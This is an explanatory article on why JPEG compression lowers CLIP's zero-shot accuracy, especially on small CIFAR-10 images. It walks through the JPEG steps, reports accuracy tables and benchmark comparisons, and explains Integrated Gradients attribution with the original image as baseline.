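# How JPEG compression lowers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and what attribution methods reveal about the cause

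## How CLIP labels an image and how JPEG changes one

CLIP, an OpenAI model that labels images by comparing them with written descriptions, is less accurate when the images have been JPEG-compressed. Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023) called this surprising in *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, because CLIP was trained on roughly 400 million web images of mixed quality, which should have prepared it for compressed ones.

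Most cameras, phones and websites store photographs as JPEGs. JPEG makes files small by discarding detail that people rarely notice, so two copies of a photograph may look the same to a person even though CLIP labels them differently.

### Two encoders trained on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries. To compare a picture with a sentence, CLIP takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

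CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, and "contrastive" describes how its two encoders learn. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. This gives more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairs. In effect, the model learns to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 options, and the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but dropped that approach because it learned far more slowly.

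OpenAI collected CLIP's training data by searching the web for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. The CLIP paper describes the queries and counts but not the file formats or compression settings. We can reasonably infer from the size and origin of the data that CLIP should tolerate JPEG, but nobody has checked this against a tally of how strongly the training images were compressed. The only random alteration during training was a square crop from a resized image, so any tolerance CLIP has came from the JPEG files already in the collection.

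Other groups have since used the same training method on other large sets of image-text pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists replications on LAION, COYO and DataComp. "CLIP" can therefore mean the training method or a particular set of trained networks. Chen and colleagues tested the networks that OpenAI released.

Those networks use two types of image encoder, ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, and each layer combines neighboring responses from the layer before, so information from distant parts of the image is combined only after many layers. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and exchanges information between all the patches from the first layer on. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the side length of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32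 cuts a 224×224 image into 49 patches, ViT-B/16 into 196, and ViT-L/14 into 256.

CLIP's image encoders usually take 224×224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers, and software resizes other images to fit. One variant of ViT-L/14 takes a larger 336×336 input, and Radford and colleagues also raised the input resolution of the biggest ResNets along with their width and depth.

### From similarity to a label, and to a loss

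CLIP is a "zero-shot" classifier, meaning that it needs no labeled examples of the classes it chooses between. The user writes down the candidate classes, and CLIP picks the one whose description has the embedding closest to the image's. Ordinary image classifiers instead learn a fixed list of classes from labeled examples.

Chen and colleagues inserted each class name into the prompt "This is an image of a {CLS}." For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, this gives ten sentences, from "This is an image of a airplane." to "This is an image of a truck." The sentence around the class name matters, partly because web captions are seldom a single word and partly because a word alone can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which means a dog in a dataset of pets and an athlete elsewhere. Their default prompt, "A photo of a {label}.", raised accuracy on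 the ImageNet benchmark by 1.3% over the class name alone.

Because the prompt is fixed, the text encoder produces the same ten class vectors for every image. Compression can therefore affect CLIP's label only through the image encoder, by moving the image's embedding closer to some class vectors or further from others.

To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each cosine by a learned scaling factor and passes the results through a softmax. If f₁ to f_C are the scaled similarities for the C classes, the probability of class k is

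p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)).

Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor at 100. At that value, a class whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable, and one whose cosine is 0.05 higher is about 150 times as probable. A small change in the image's embedding can therefore change the probabilities a lot.

Accuracy records only whether the most probable class is the right one. A finer measure is the cross-entropy loss on the true class, which Chen and colleagues used for their analysis:

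loss = −ln p_true.

The loss is 0 when CLIP gives the true class a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If CLIP gives ten classes equal probability, the loss is 2.30. Because the loss varies smoothly with the pixels, the attribution method that Chen and colleagues applied can estimate how much each pixel contributed to a change in the loss.

Their test of ViT-B/32 on a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck shows that label and loss can fail to change together. The loss values here are calculated from the probabilities they report.

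| Version of the image | Probability of "truck" | Loss | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7724 | 0.26 | truck |
| JPEG quality 75 | 0.4120 | 0.89 | truck |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.3104 | 1.17 | automobile |
| JPEG quality 25 | 0.1449 | 1.93 | automobile |

At quality 75, the probability of "truck" has almost halved, but CLIP still labels the image correctly, so the number of correct answers doesn't change. The label becomes wrong only at quality 50.

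Compression can improve CLIP's prediction on a single image, even though it lowers accuracy across thousands of images. In the same set of examples, ViT-B/32 labels one airplane "bird" in the original and at quality 75, but labels it correctly at qualities 50 and 25, while the loss falls from 1.41 to 1.08.

### How JPEG compresses an image

The Joint Photographic Experts Group, which gave JPEG its name, wrote the standard that the International Telecommunication Union approved as *Information technology* (1992). The standard covers several modes, and this section describes the common lossy one, which works on blocks of pixels.

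**Color conversion.** A digital image normally stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. JPEG software first converts them to one brightness value, Y, and two color values, Cb and Cr. Rearranged to show that Cb and Cr measure how far blue and red depart from the brightness, the formulas in Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) are

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B  
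Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)  
Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y).

Any gray pixel has Cb and Cr equal to 128, so Y holds all of its information. The conversion by itself loses almost no information, but it lets the later steps store color less precisely than brightness.

**Chroma subsampling.** The software then reduces the resolution of the two color channels. By default, libjpeg, a free library that much imaging software uses, keeps one Cb and one Cr value for each 2×2 square of pixels. This reduces the data for four pixels from twelve numbers to six.

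**Blocks.** Next the software cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, padding the image at the right and bottom if its sides are not multiples of eight. It subtracts 128 from every value to center the range on zero, then processes each block separately. With the default subsampling, a block of color values covers 16×16 pixels of the image.

**The discrete cosine transform.** The transform, DCT for short, rewrites the 64 values of a block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. A coefficient states how strongly each pattern is present. For a pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each running from 0 to 7, the coefficient is

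S(v,u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(y,x) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

where s(y,x) is the value at column x and row y, the sum runs over all 64 positions, C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 at every other frequency. The coefficient at u = v = 0 is eight times the average of the block. Low frequencies describe gradual shading and high frequencies describe fine texture and sharp edges. The transform discards nothing, since its inverse recovers the block from the 64 coefficients up to tiny errors of arithmetic.

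**Division and rounding.** The software divides each coefficient by the corresponding entry Q(v,u) of an 8×8 quantization table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. This rounding causes the loss of detail, apart from what subsampling has already removed. Larger entries make the rounding coarser, and a coefficient smaller in magnitude than half its entry becomes zero. The example tables in the standard have small entries for low frequencies and mostly much larger ones for high frequencies, so the rounding affects fine detail most.

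**Storage and decoding.** The software packs the rounded numbers into a compact code without further loss; long runs of zeros take very little space. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each stored number by its table entry, applies the inverse transform, adds 128 and limits the results to the range 0 to 255. It then enlarges the color channels to full size and converts the picture back to red, green and blue. The decoder cannot recover the fractions lost in rounding, so every coefficient that rounded to the same whole number comes back as the same value.

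### The quality factor and one coefficient

The quality setting that users know, from 1 to 100, is not part of the standard. ITU prescribes no default quantization tables and offers two, one for brightness and one for color, as examples only. The familiar scale comes from libjpeg, whose source file Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*, wrote for the Independent JPEG Group. The code turns a quality factor Q into a percentage S by which it scales the example tables:

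S = 5000/Q for Q below 50  
S = 200 − 2Q for Q from 50 up.

It multiplies each table entry by S, adds 50, divides by 100 and drops the fraction. It raises results below 1 to 1 and, with the default settings, caps results at 255. Debian's *jcparam.c*, from the later libjpeg 8, contains the same rule.

Quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged. Quality 75, the library's default, halves their entries, and quality 25 doubles them. At quality 100, S is 0 and every entry becomes 1, but the software still rounds each coefficient to a whole number, so the compression is still lossy.

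A coefficient in the brightness channel might be 40, for instance, at a position where the example table has the entry 51. This position, in the top row and seventh column, represents a pattern of fine vertical stripes with three full waves across the eight pixels.

| Quality factor | S | Scaled entry | 40 ÷ entry | Rounded | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 26 | 1.54 | 2 | 52 |
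| 50 | 100 | 51 | 0.78 | 1 | 51 |
| 25 | 200 | 102 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

In the original block, the stripes reach about 6.5 gray levels above and below the average. Compression at quality 75 or 50 strengthens them slightly, to more than 8 levels. Compression at quality 25 removes them, as it would any stripes in this pattern with a coefficient between −51 and 51.

The decoded value differs from the original by 12 at quality 75 and by 11 at quality 50. The error can be smaller at the lower quality because it depends on where the coefficient falls between two steps. The largest possible error is half the scaled entry, and it grows steadily with stronger compression, from 13 to 25.5 to 51.

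### What the damage looks like

Rounding removes some patterns from an image and adds others that weren't there. Chen and colleagues mention a visible loss of detail as quality falls and blocky artifacts at the strongest compression settings. Rounding also causes ringing and color bleeding.

Lost detail is the easiest effect to explain. The textures of grass, fur and fabric depend on many weak high-frequency coefficients, each of which can round to zero, as happened with the stripes above. When many of them do, the region turns smooth.

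Blocking arises because the software rounds each block separately. In a sky that brightens by half a gray level per pixel from left to right, the coefficient that describes this slope within a block is about 9. At quality 25 its table entry is 22, so it rounds to zero. The block's average is kept, rounded to the nearest four gray levels. The smooth sky becomes a series of flat strips eight pixels wide, with a visible jump of four levels between strips.

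Ringing is a ripple beside a sharp edge. A sharp edge is made of several frequencies in exact proportions, and rounding changes those proportions. If the left half of a gray block has the value 78 and the right half 178, a row decodes to approximately 82, 74, 86, 70, 186, 170, 182, 174 after compression at quality 25. Both halves now have stripes that differ from the original values by up to eight gray levels. At quality 75, the same block stays within three levels of the original.

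Color bleeding comes mostly from subsampling, though coarse quantization of the color channels adds to it. In a 2×2 square where each row has a pure red pixel beside a mid-gray one (128 in each of red, green and blue), the encoder averages the four pixels' Cb values and their Cr values. If the decoder gives these averages to all four pixels, the gray ones become roughly 217, 90 and 90. Red has spread into the gray, although the edge stays in the right place in the brightness channel.

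ITU based JPEG's example quantization tables on experiments with the thresholds of human vision. It adds that if the entries are halved, the decoded image is "usually nearly indistinguishable from the source image". libjpeg uses halved entries at quality 75. CLIP's accuracy had already fallen at that setting with every image encoder Chen and colleagues tested.

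## How much accuracy CLIP loses, and why image size matters

Chen and colleagues reported at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023 how JPEG compression affects the nine image encoders that OpenAI released for CLIP, five ResNets and four ViTs. Accuracy drops sharply on very small images. ViT-B/32 labels 88% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 48% after compression at quality 25. The same setting lowers accuracy much less on somewhat larger images.

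### Nine encoders on two sets of pictures

Chen and colleagues made four versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images of 32×32 pixels. They left the images in one version unchanged and saved those in the other three as JPEGs at quality 75, 50 or 25 with PIL, a Python imaging library. They repeated the test on STL-10, whose images are 96×96 pixels. The two sets share nine of their ten classes, but STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. The prompt stayed the same throughout.

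Their scores appear to be ordinary accuracy, although they describe the measure as average precision over the ten classes. Precision for the class "truck" normally means the share of images labeled "truck" that actually show trucks. STL-10's training set has 5,000 labeled images, and all 36 scores they report for it are exact multiples of 0.0002, which is one image in 5,000. Accuracy on 5,000 images is always such a multiple, while an average of ten precisions generally would not be. The table below therefore treats the scores as accuracy, in percent.

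| Image encoder | CIFAR-10 original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 | STL-10 original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.4 | 54.6 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| ResNet101 | 79.3 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 34.4 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 85.8 |
| ResNet50x4 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 49.5 | 35.2 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| ResNet50x16 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 56.1 | 40.5 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
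| ResNet50x64 | 83.5 | 67.8 | 58.7 | 45.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.3 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 47.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.5 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 48.5 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.4 | 86.0 | 77.4 | 61.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 94.9 | 84.7 | 75.7 | 59.9 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

Every encoder loses accuracy at every step down in JPEG quality, on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the encoders already lose 9 to 18 percentage points at quality 75, and they lose 34 to 45 at quality 25. ResNet101 ends lowest, at 34.4%, still well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

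On STL-10, no encoder loses more than 3 points at quality 75. At quality 25, losses range from 3.4 points for ViT-L/14 to 13.4 for ResNet50.

These differences are too large to be explained by sampling error. With 10,000 images, the standard error of a score is at most half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues also ran the whole test on the training images of both sets, 50,000 from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from STL-10, which serve as extra test images for a zero-shot classifier. Every score was within one percentage point of the corresponding score in the table.

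At quality 25, ViT-L/14 loses ten times as many points on CIFAR-10 (34.1) as on STL-10 (3.4). The other encoders lose 2.7 to 8 times as many points on CIFAR-10 as on STL-10.

### Why small pictures may suffer more

Chen and colleagues point out the smaller drops on STL-10 but don't explain them. Image size is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it.

JPEG uses 8×8-pixel blocks whatever the image size. The brightness channel of a CIFAR-10 image therefore has only 16 blocks, and each covers a large part of the object. Enlarging the image to the 224×224 pixels that most CLIP encoders take also enlarges the blocks.

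| Image size when compressed | Brightness blocks | Enlargement to 224 pixels | Width of one block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 7 times | 56 pixels |
| 96×96 (STL-10) | 144 | 2.33 times | about 19 pixels |
| 224×224 | 784 | none | 8 pixels |

The color channels are even coarser, because subsampling leaves only four blocks to cover all the color in a CIFAR-10 image. After enlargement, each block is 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

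This arithmetic holds only if Chen and colleagues compressed the images before enlarging them. They don't state the order explicitly, but their description implies it. They first create compressed copies of the dataset, and they say they had to resize the images because CLIP accepts only inputs of a fixed size.

A result from another group supports this reading. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of damaged CIFAR-10 images that includes JPEGs compressed at 32×32 pixels. The encoder labeled 56.7% of the JPEGs correctly at quality 40. Linear interpolation between Chen and colleagues' scores at qualities 50 and 25 gives 56.0% at the same quality. The two tests used slightly different prompts, but such close agreement would be surprising if Chen and colleagues had enlarged the images before compressing them.

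Block size relative to the image determines which details JPEG rounds most coarsely. Suppose a picture contains faint vertical stripes, such as a fence, with twelve full waves across its width. Each block contains three waves if the image is 32 pixels wide, but only one if it is 96 pixels wide. At quality 25, the entry in the brightness table is 102 for the three-wave pattern and 20 for the one-wave pattern, so JPEG rounds the stripes more coarsely in the smaller image.

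If the stripes line up with the blocks, JPEG therefore erases them from the small image when they reach less than about 8 gray levels above and below the average. At the same quality factor, it erases them from the larger version of the picture only when they reach less than about 1.6 levels.

Twelve waves is close to sixteen, the most that 32 pixels can hold. In an image this small, the outline of a beak or a wheel depends on the high frequencies that JPEG rounds most coarsely. In a larger image, the same outline spreads over more pixels and falls into lower frequencies, where the table entries are small, so JPEG removes mostly texture.

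The false edges between blocks also change in scale. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, they outline squares a quarter as wide as the picture, about the size of a dog's head or a truck's cab. Chen and colleagues resized images with bicubic interpolation, a smooth method that softens these edges but leaves the difference in shade between neighboring blocks.

JPEG compression should do less harm to ordinary photographs, because they are shrunk before they reach CLIP's encoder. A photograph whose shorter side has 3,000 pixels shrinks about thirteenfold, which leaves each JPEG block narrower than one pixel, so most of the damage should average out. If image size explains the heavy losses on CIFAR-10, those losses apply to thumbnails and small crops and are little guide to how CLIP handles phone photographs.

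Enlarging a compressed picture further doesn't restore the detail it lost. ViT-L/14@336px uses the same 14-pixel patches as ViT-L/14 but takes a 336×336 input instead of 224×224, so it spreads each JPEG block in a CIFAR-10 picture over 36 patches rather than 16. On both test sets, it scores slightly lower than ViT-L/14 at all three JPEG qualities, by as much as 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 at quality 50.

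### What else differs between the two sets

Besides image size, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 also differ in CLIP's accuracy before compression. ViT-L/14 labels 99.2% of the original STL-10 images correctly, often with a wide margin over the next class. An image can therefore lose much of the evidence for its class before its label changes, so accuracy barely reflects the loss.

Comparing odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one, partly corrects for the ceiling effect. At quality 25, ViT-L/14's odds fall from 20.6 to 1.6 on CIFAR-10, a factor of 13, and from 131 to 23 on STL-10, a factor of 5.7. The drop on CIFAR-10 is ten times as large as on STL-10 in percentage points, but the factor by which the odds fall is only 2.3 times as large. For ViT-B/32, the odds fall by factors of 8.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on STL-10. Part of the contrast between the two datasets is therefore a ceiling effect,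 so less of it can be due to image size.

The two datasets also contain different photographs, and one has a frog class where the other has a monkey class. Telling a frog from a bird may be harder than telling a monkey from a bird, particularly in a blurred image. The pictures may also differ in how much of the frame the object fills.

Earlier compression may also affect the results. STL-10's labeled images come from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification* (2023) reports that ImageNet's files are already JPEGs, with an uneven mix of compression settings. The "original" images therefore already had some compression damage, although shrinking them to 96 pixels would have averaged away much of it.

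Some evidence suggests that repeated compression matters little. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) compressed ImageNet pictures repeatedly and found that a ResNet50 classifier's accuracy depended mainly on the quality setting and stayed fairly stable with more cycles. However, this is a weak test, because a second pass at the same setting mostly rounds numbers that the first pass has already rounded.

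To isolate the effect of image size, a researcher could shrink one set of large, uncompressed photographs to 32, 64, 96 and 224 pixels, compress every version at the same quality factors, and enlarge them all to 224 pixels. The photographs, classes and prompt would be the same at every size. Comparing each compressed version with an uncompressed copy that was shrunk and enlarged the same way would separate the accuracy lost to compression from the accuracy lost to shrinking. If the 32-pixel versions still lost far more accuracy to compression than the others, size would be the reason.

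An easier experiment would use only CIFAR-10 and enlarge each image to 224×224 before compressing it, so that each block is 8 pixels across in the enlarged image instead of 56. If the size hypothesis is right, most of ViT-L/14's 34-point loss at quality 25 should disappear. The ceiling effect and the choice of photographs could not explain that result, because the original images would be the same in both conditions.

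Chen and colleagues ran neither experiment. *Picking Up Quantization Steps* comes closer, applying the same 18 quality factors, from 95 down to 10, to test images from both CIFAR and ImageNet. But the two datasets contain different photographs and classes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of image size from that of content either.

### JPEG on the corruption benchmarks

Further evidence comes from ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) introduced. This test set contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from 32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes.

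The severity levels do not correspond to the same JPEG settings on each benchmark. YAMLE, a machine-learning library whose code adapts the benchmark's original software, lists these quality factors:

| Image size | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C) | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| 64 pixels | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
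| Larger (ImageNet-C) | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The mildest JPEG setting in ImageNet-C is the strongest one that Chen and colleagues used. CIFAR-10-C has smaller images and uses milder settings, the strongest of which falls between Chen and colleagues' qualities of 50 and 25.

CLIP's scores on these benchmarks appear mostly in papers on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it processes unlabeled test images. These papers usually include the unadapted model's scores for comparison. They also usually report only severity 5, a convention that *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) follows explicitly.

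In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 66.6% on CIFAR-100 and 67.7% on ImageNet when the images are undamaged. Bao and colleagues report the matching JPEG score for CIFAR-100-C. The two groups evidently tested in the same way, because both report an average of 35.8% for this encoder over all 15 kinds of damage. For ImageNet-C, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a JPEG score of 33.5% for unadapted CLIP. This score is probably for ViT-B/16 at severity 5, since the paper's average of 25.7% over the 15 kinds of damage is close to the 24.5% that Maharana and colleagues report for that combination.

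| Benchmark | JPEG quality | Encoder | Undamaged images | JPEG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | ViT-B/32 | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | ViT-B/16 | 66.6% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 7 | ViT-B/16 (probably) | 67.7% | 33.5% |

The last two rows make a better comparison than CIFAR-10 and STL-10 do. Accuracy falls from about 67% to about 33% on both benchmarks, probably with the same encoder, so a ceiling effect cannot account for any difference. Yet the compression is far stronger on the larger images. Quality 40, used on the 32-pixel images, multiplies the example quantization tables by 1.25, while quality 7, used on the ImageNet photographs, multiplies them by about 7.1, up to the cap of 255. The rounding therefore had to be more than five times as coarse to lower accuracy by the same amount on the ImageNet photographs.

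This fits the size hypothesis well but doesn't prove it, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, and the photographs differ. Absolute scores also vary between papers. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) reports 27.2% on the JPEG images of CIFAR-100-C, apparently also for ViT-B/16, which is five points below Bao and colleagues' figure. A five-point difference would not change the conclusion, because the gap between quality 40 and quality 7 is so wide.

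JPEG compression also looks worse on small images when compared with other kinds of damage. On CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 is 56.7% accurate under JPEG compression, below its average of 59.0% over the 15 kinds of damage. On ImageNet-C, accuracy under JPEG compression is 33.5%, well above the average of 25.7%, and only fog and brightness changes leave accuracy higher.

Older work on networks trained with ordinary labels found similar results. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found no significant drop in accuracy on ImageNet between JPEG quality 100 and quality 20, so its main JPEG tests covered qualities from 20 down to 2. Strong enough compression still harms such models on large photographs. *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 59.5%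 when images were compressed to 0.1 bits per pixel with BPG, a newer format.

Severity 5 of ImageNet-C is a poor guide to ordinary JPEG files because it uses quality 7. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) excluded quality settings below 10 from its experiments because so little information survives there. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out severity 5 for all kinds of damage because it alters the pictures too drastically. At severity 4, where JPEG quality is 10, *SwordBench* found drops that were consistent across several encoders only for two kinds of noise, and not for JPEG, although this check covered only a few visual concepts.

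Chen and colleagues used a single prompt, but this probably had little effect on these losses. Maharana and colleagues tried several relevant prompts on images at severity 5 and saw no drastic change in average accuracy with any of four encoders. *Uniformity First* (2025) named the type of damage in the prompt, which lowered accuracy. Both results are averages over many kinds of damage, so some prompt might still help with JPEG alone.

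### Larger and newer encoders

Among OpenAI's ViTs, the large model, ViT-L/14, loses the least accuracy. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, and ViT-L/14 scores about 85 points above that before compression. At quality 25 it keeps 60% of that margin, while ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each keep 48% of theirs. The benefit of smaller patches alone doesn't last as compression increases. ViT-B/16 loses less than ViT-B/32 at quality 75, but slightly more at quality 25.

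Model size helps the ResNets less consistently. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 keeps 42% of its lead over chance, the larger ResNet101 keeps 35%, and the largest, ResNet50x64, keeps 48%. The pattern is more regular on STL-10, where the loss at quality 25 shrinks from 13.4 points for ResNet50 to 6.0 for ResNet50x64. The larger ResNets also take larger inputs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of input size.

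Larger models also score higher on the corruption benchmarks. On ImageNet-C's JPEG images, Bao and colleagues measured 42.2% for ViT-L/14, compared with the 33.5% that is probably for ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100-C, *Semantic Anchor Transport* reports 39.1%, apparently for ViT-L/14, compared with 27.2% for the smaller encoder. Some of this advantage comes from the larger model's higher accuracy on undamaged images, so it doesn't necessarily lose less accuracy to compression.

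Much less is known about newer encoders. Test-time adaptation papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly still test the networks that OpenAI released in 2021. *From Inference to Adaptation*, from August 2026, uses ViT-B/16 by default. *Uniformity First* is an exception, because it tested a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images and captions. That model's accuracy also fell significantly on ImageNet-C at severity 5, so a different and larger training set did not remove the general weakness to damaged images.

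SigLIP 2, a more recent family of image and text encoders from Google, seems to have no published score on JPEG images from these benchmarks. A fair comparison would also need each encoder's accuracy on the same images before compression, since a newer model may score higher on JPEGs only because it is more accurate in general. For now, the evidence that some encoders lose less accuracy comes from comparing models of different sizes in OpenAI's 2021 series.

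## How Integrated Gradients divides the change in loss among pixels

When compression raises CLIP's loss on a picture, the rise may come from a few pixels or from small changes all over the image. Chen and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to explain individual predictions of neural networks. It compares a network's output for the input of interest with its output for a baseline input, and gives each feature of the input a share of the difference.

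### The definition

Let x0 be the baseline, x1 the input and F the function whose change needs explaining. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from x0 to x1, along which every feature changes at a steady rate. A fraction α of the way along, the input is x0 + α(x1 − x0). The share of feature i is

IG_i = (x1_i − x0_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x0 + α(x1 − x0)) dα.

The gradient for feature i, ∂F/∂x_i, measures how fast F changes when only that feature changes slightly. The integral averages this gradient over the whole line. A feature's share is therefore the amount it changes multiplied by its average gradient.

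For most CLIP encoders, the features are the 150,528 color values of the resized image, and a pixel's share is the sum of the shares of its three color values. Suppose compression raises one color value from 120 to 128, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that value averages 0.001 along the line. That value's share is then 8 × 0.001 = 0.008.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the two factors as "Delta" and "Cumulated Gradients". Separating them helps explain why a pixel's share is small. Either compression hardly changed the pixel, the loss was hardly sensitive to it, or positive gradients on one part of the line offset negative gradients on another.

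Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line because the gradient at a single point can miss a change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The output changes by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the gradient at the input is 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance of 2 to get the correct change of 1.

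### What the method guarantees

Sundararajan and colleagues based the method on two requirements. The first, sensitivity, is that if a baseline and an input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero share. The plain gradient does not meet this requirement in the example above.

The second requirement is implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if their internal layers differ. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the gradients of the output with respect to the input, and these are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

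Completeness is a third property, and it is the one that makes the method an accounting of the loss. The shares of all features add up to F(x1) − F(x0). To see why, let g(α) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σ (x1_i − x0_i) × ∂F/∂x_i,

where the sum runs over all features. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the total change in output. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the shares.

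The derivation needs the gradients to exist at almost every point of the line. Networks have kinks where gradients don't exist, but a line normally crosses them only at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives an exception using max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on this function's kink, so the integral is undefined. The line between two photographs is unlikely to run along a kink in this way.

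These three properties do not guarantee an informative map. A method that ignored the gradients and gave every feature an equal share of the change in output would satisfy all three, yet its map would be the same flat color for every image. The shares would add up to the total change (completeness), every feature would get a nonzero share whenever the output changed (sensitivity), and the shares would depend only on the outputs (implementation invariance).

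Chen and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they call Integrated Gradients the only attribution method that satisfies both sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves wrote that it "certainly isn't the unique method to do so". The equal split fails a further requirement, called "dummy" or sensitivity(b), that a feature must get a share of zero if the function doesn't depend on it. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement too.

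### The original image as baseline

For each picture, Chen and colleagues took the original as the baseline and a compressed copy as the input. Their function F was the cross-entropy loss on the true class, with the text prompt held fixed. The shares add up to the loss on the compressed copy minus the loss on the original. A positive share means the change in that pixel raised the loss. Chen and colleagues computed shares for two encoders, ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, at JPEG qualities 75, 50 and 25.

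This choice departs from the usual advice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and for which the network's score is close to zero, such as a black image. They wanted to explain why a network recognizes an object, so the baseline had to represent the object's absence. *IG2* (2024) notes that there is no consensus on the best baseline.

With a black baseline, the pixels' shares would add up to the difference in loss between a compressed image of a truck and a black image. Most of that difference would come from the presence of the truck, so the effect of compression would be hard to distinguish.

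With the original image as the baseline, a pixel that compression did not change has x1_i − x0_i = 0, so its share is exactly zero. If we instead computed shares against a black baseline for both the original and the compressed copy, then subtracted one set from the other, the differences would still add up to the total change in loss. But unchanged pixels would also receive shares, because their average gradients depend on the other pixels, which differ between the two images.

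Black baselines have another disadvantage. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline's color. With a black baseline, for example, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for its recognition. A baseline of another color causes the same problem for pixels of that color. When the original photograph is the baseline, this property is useful, because the pixels that get no credit are those that compression left unchanged.

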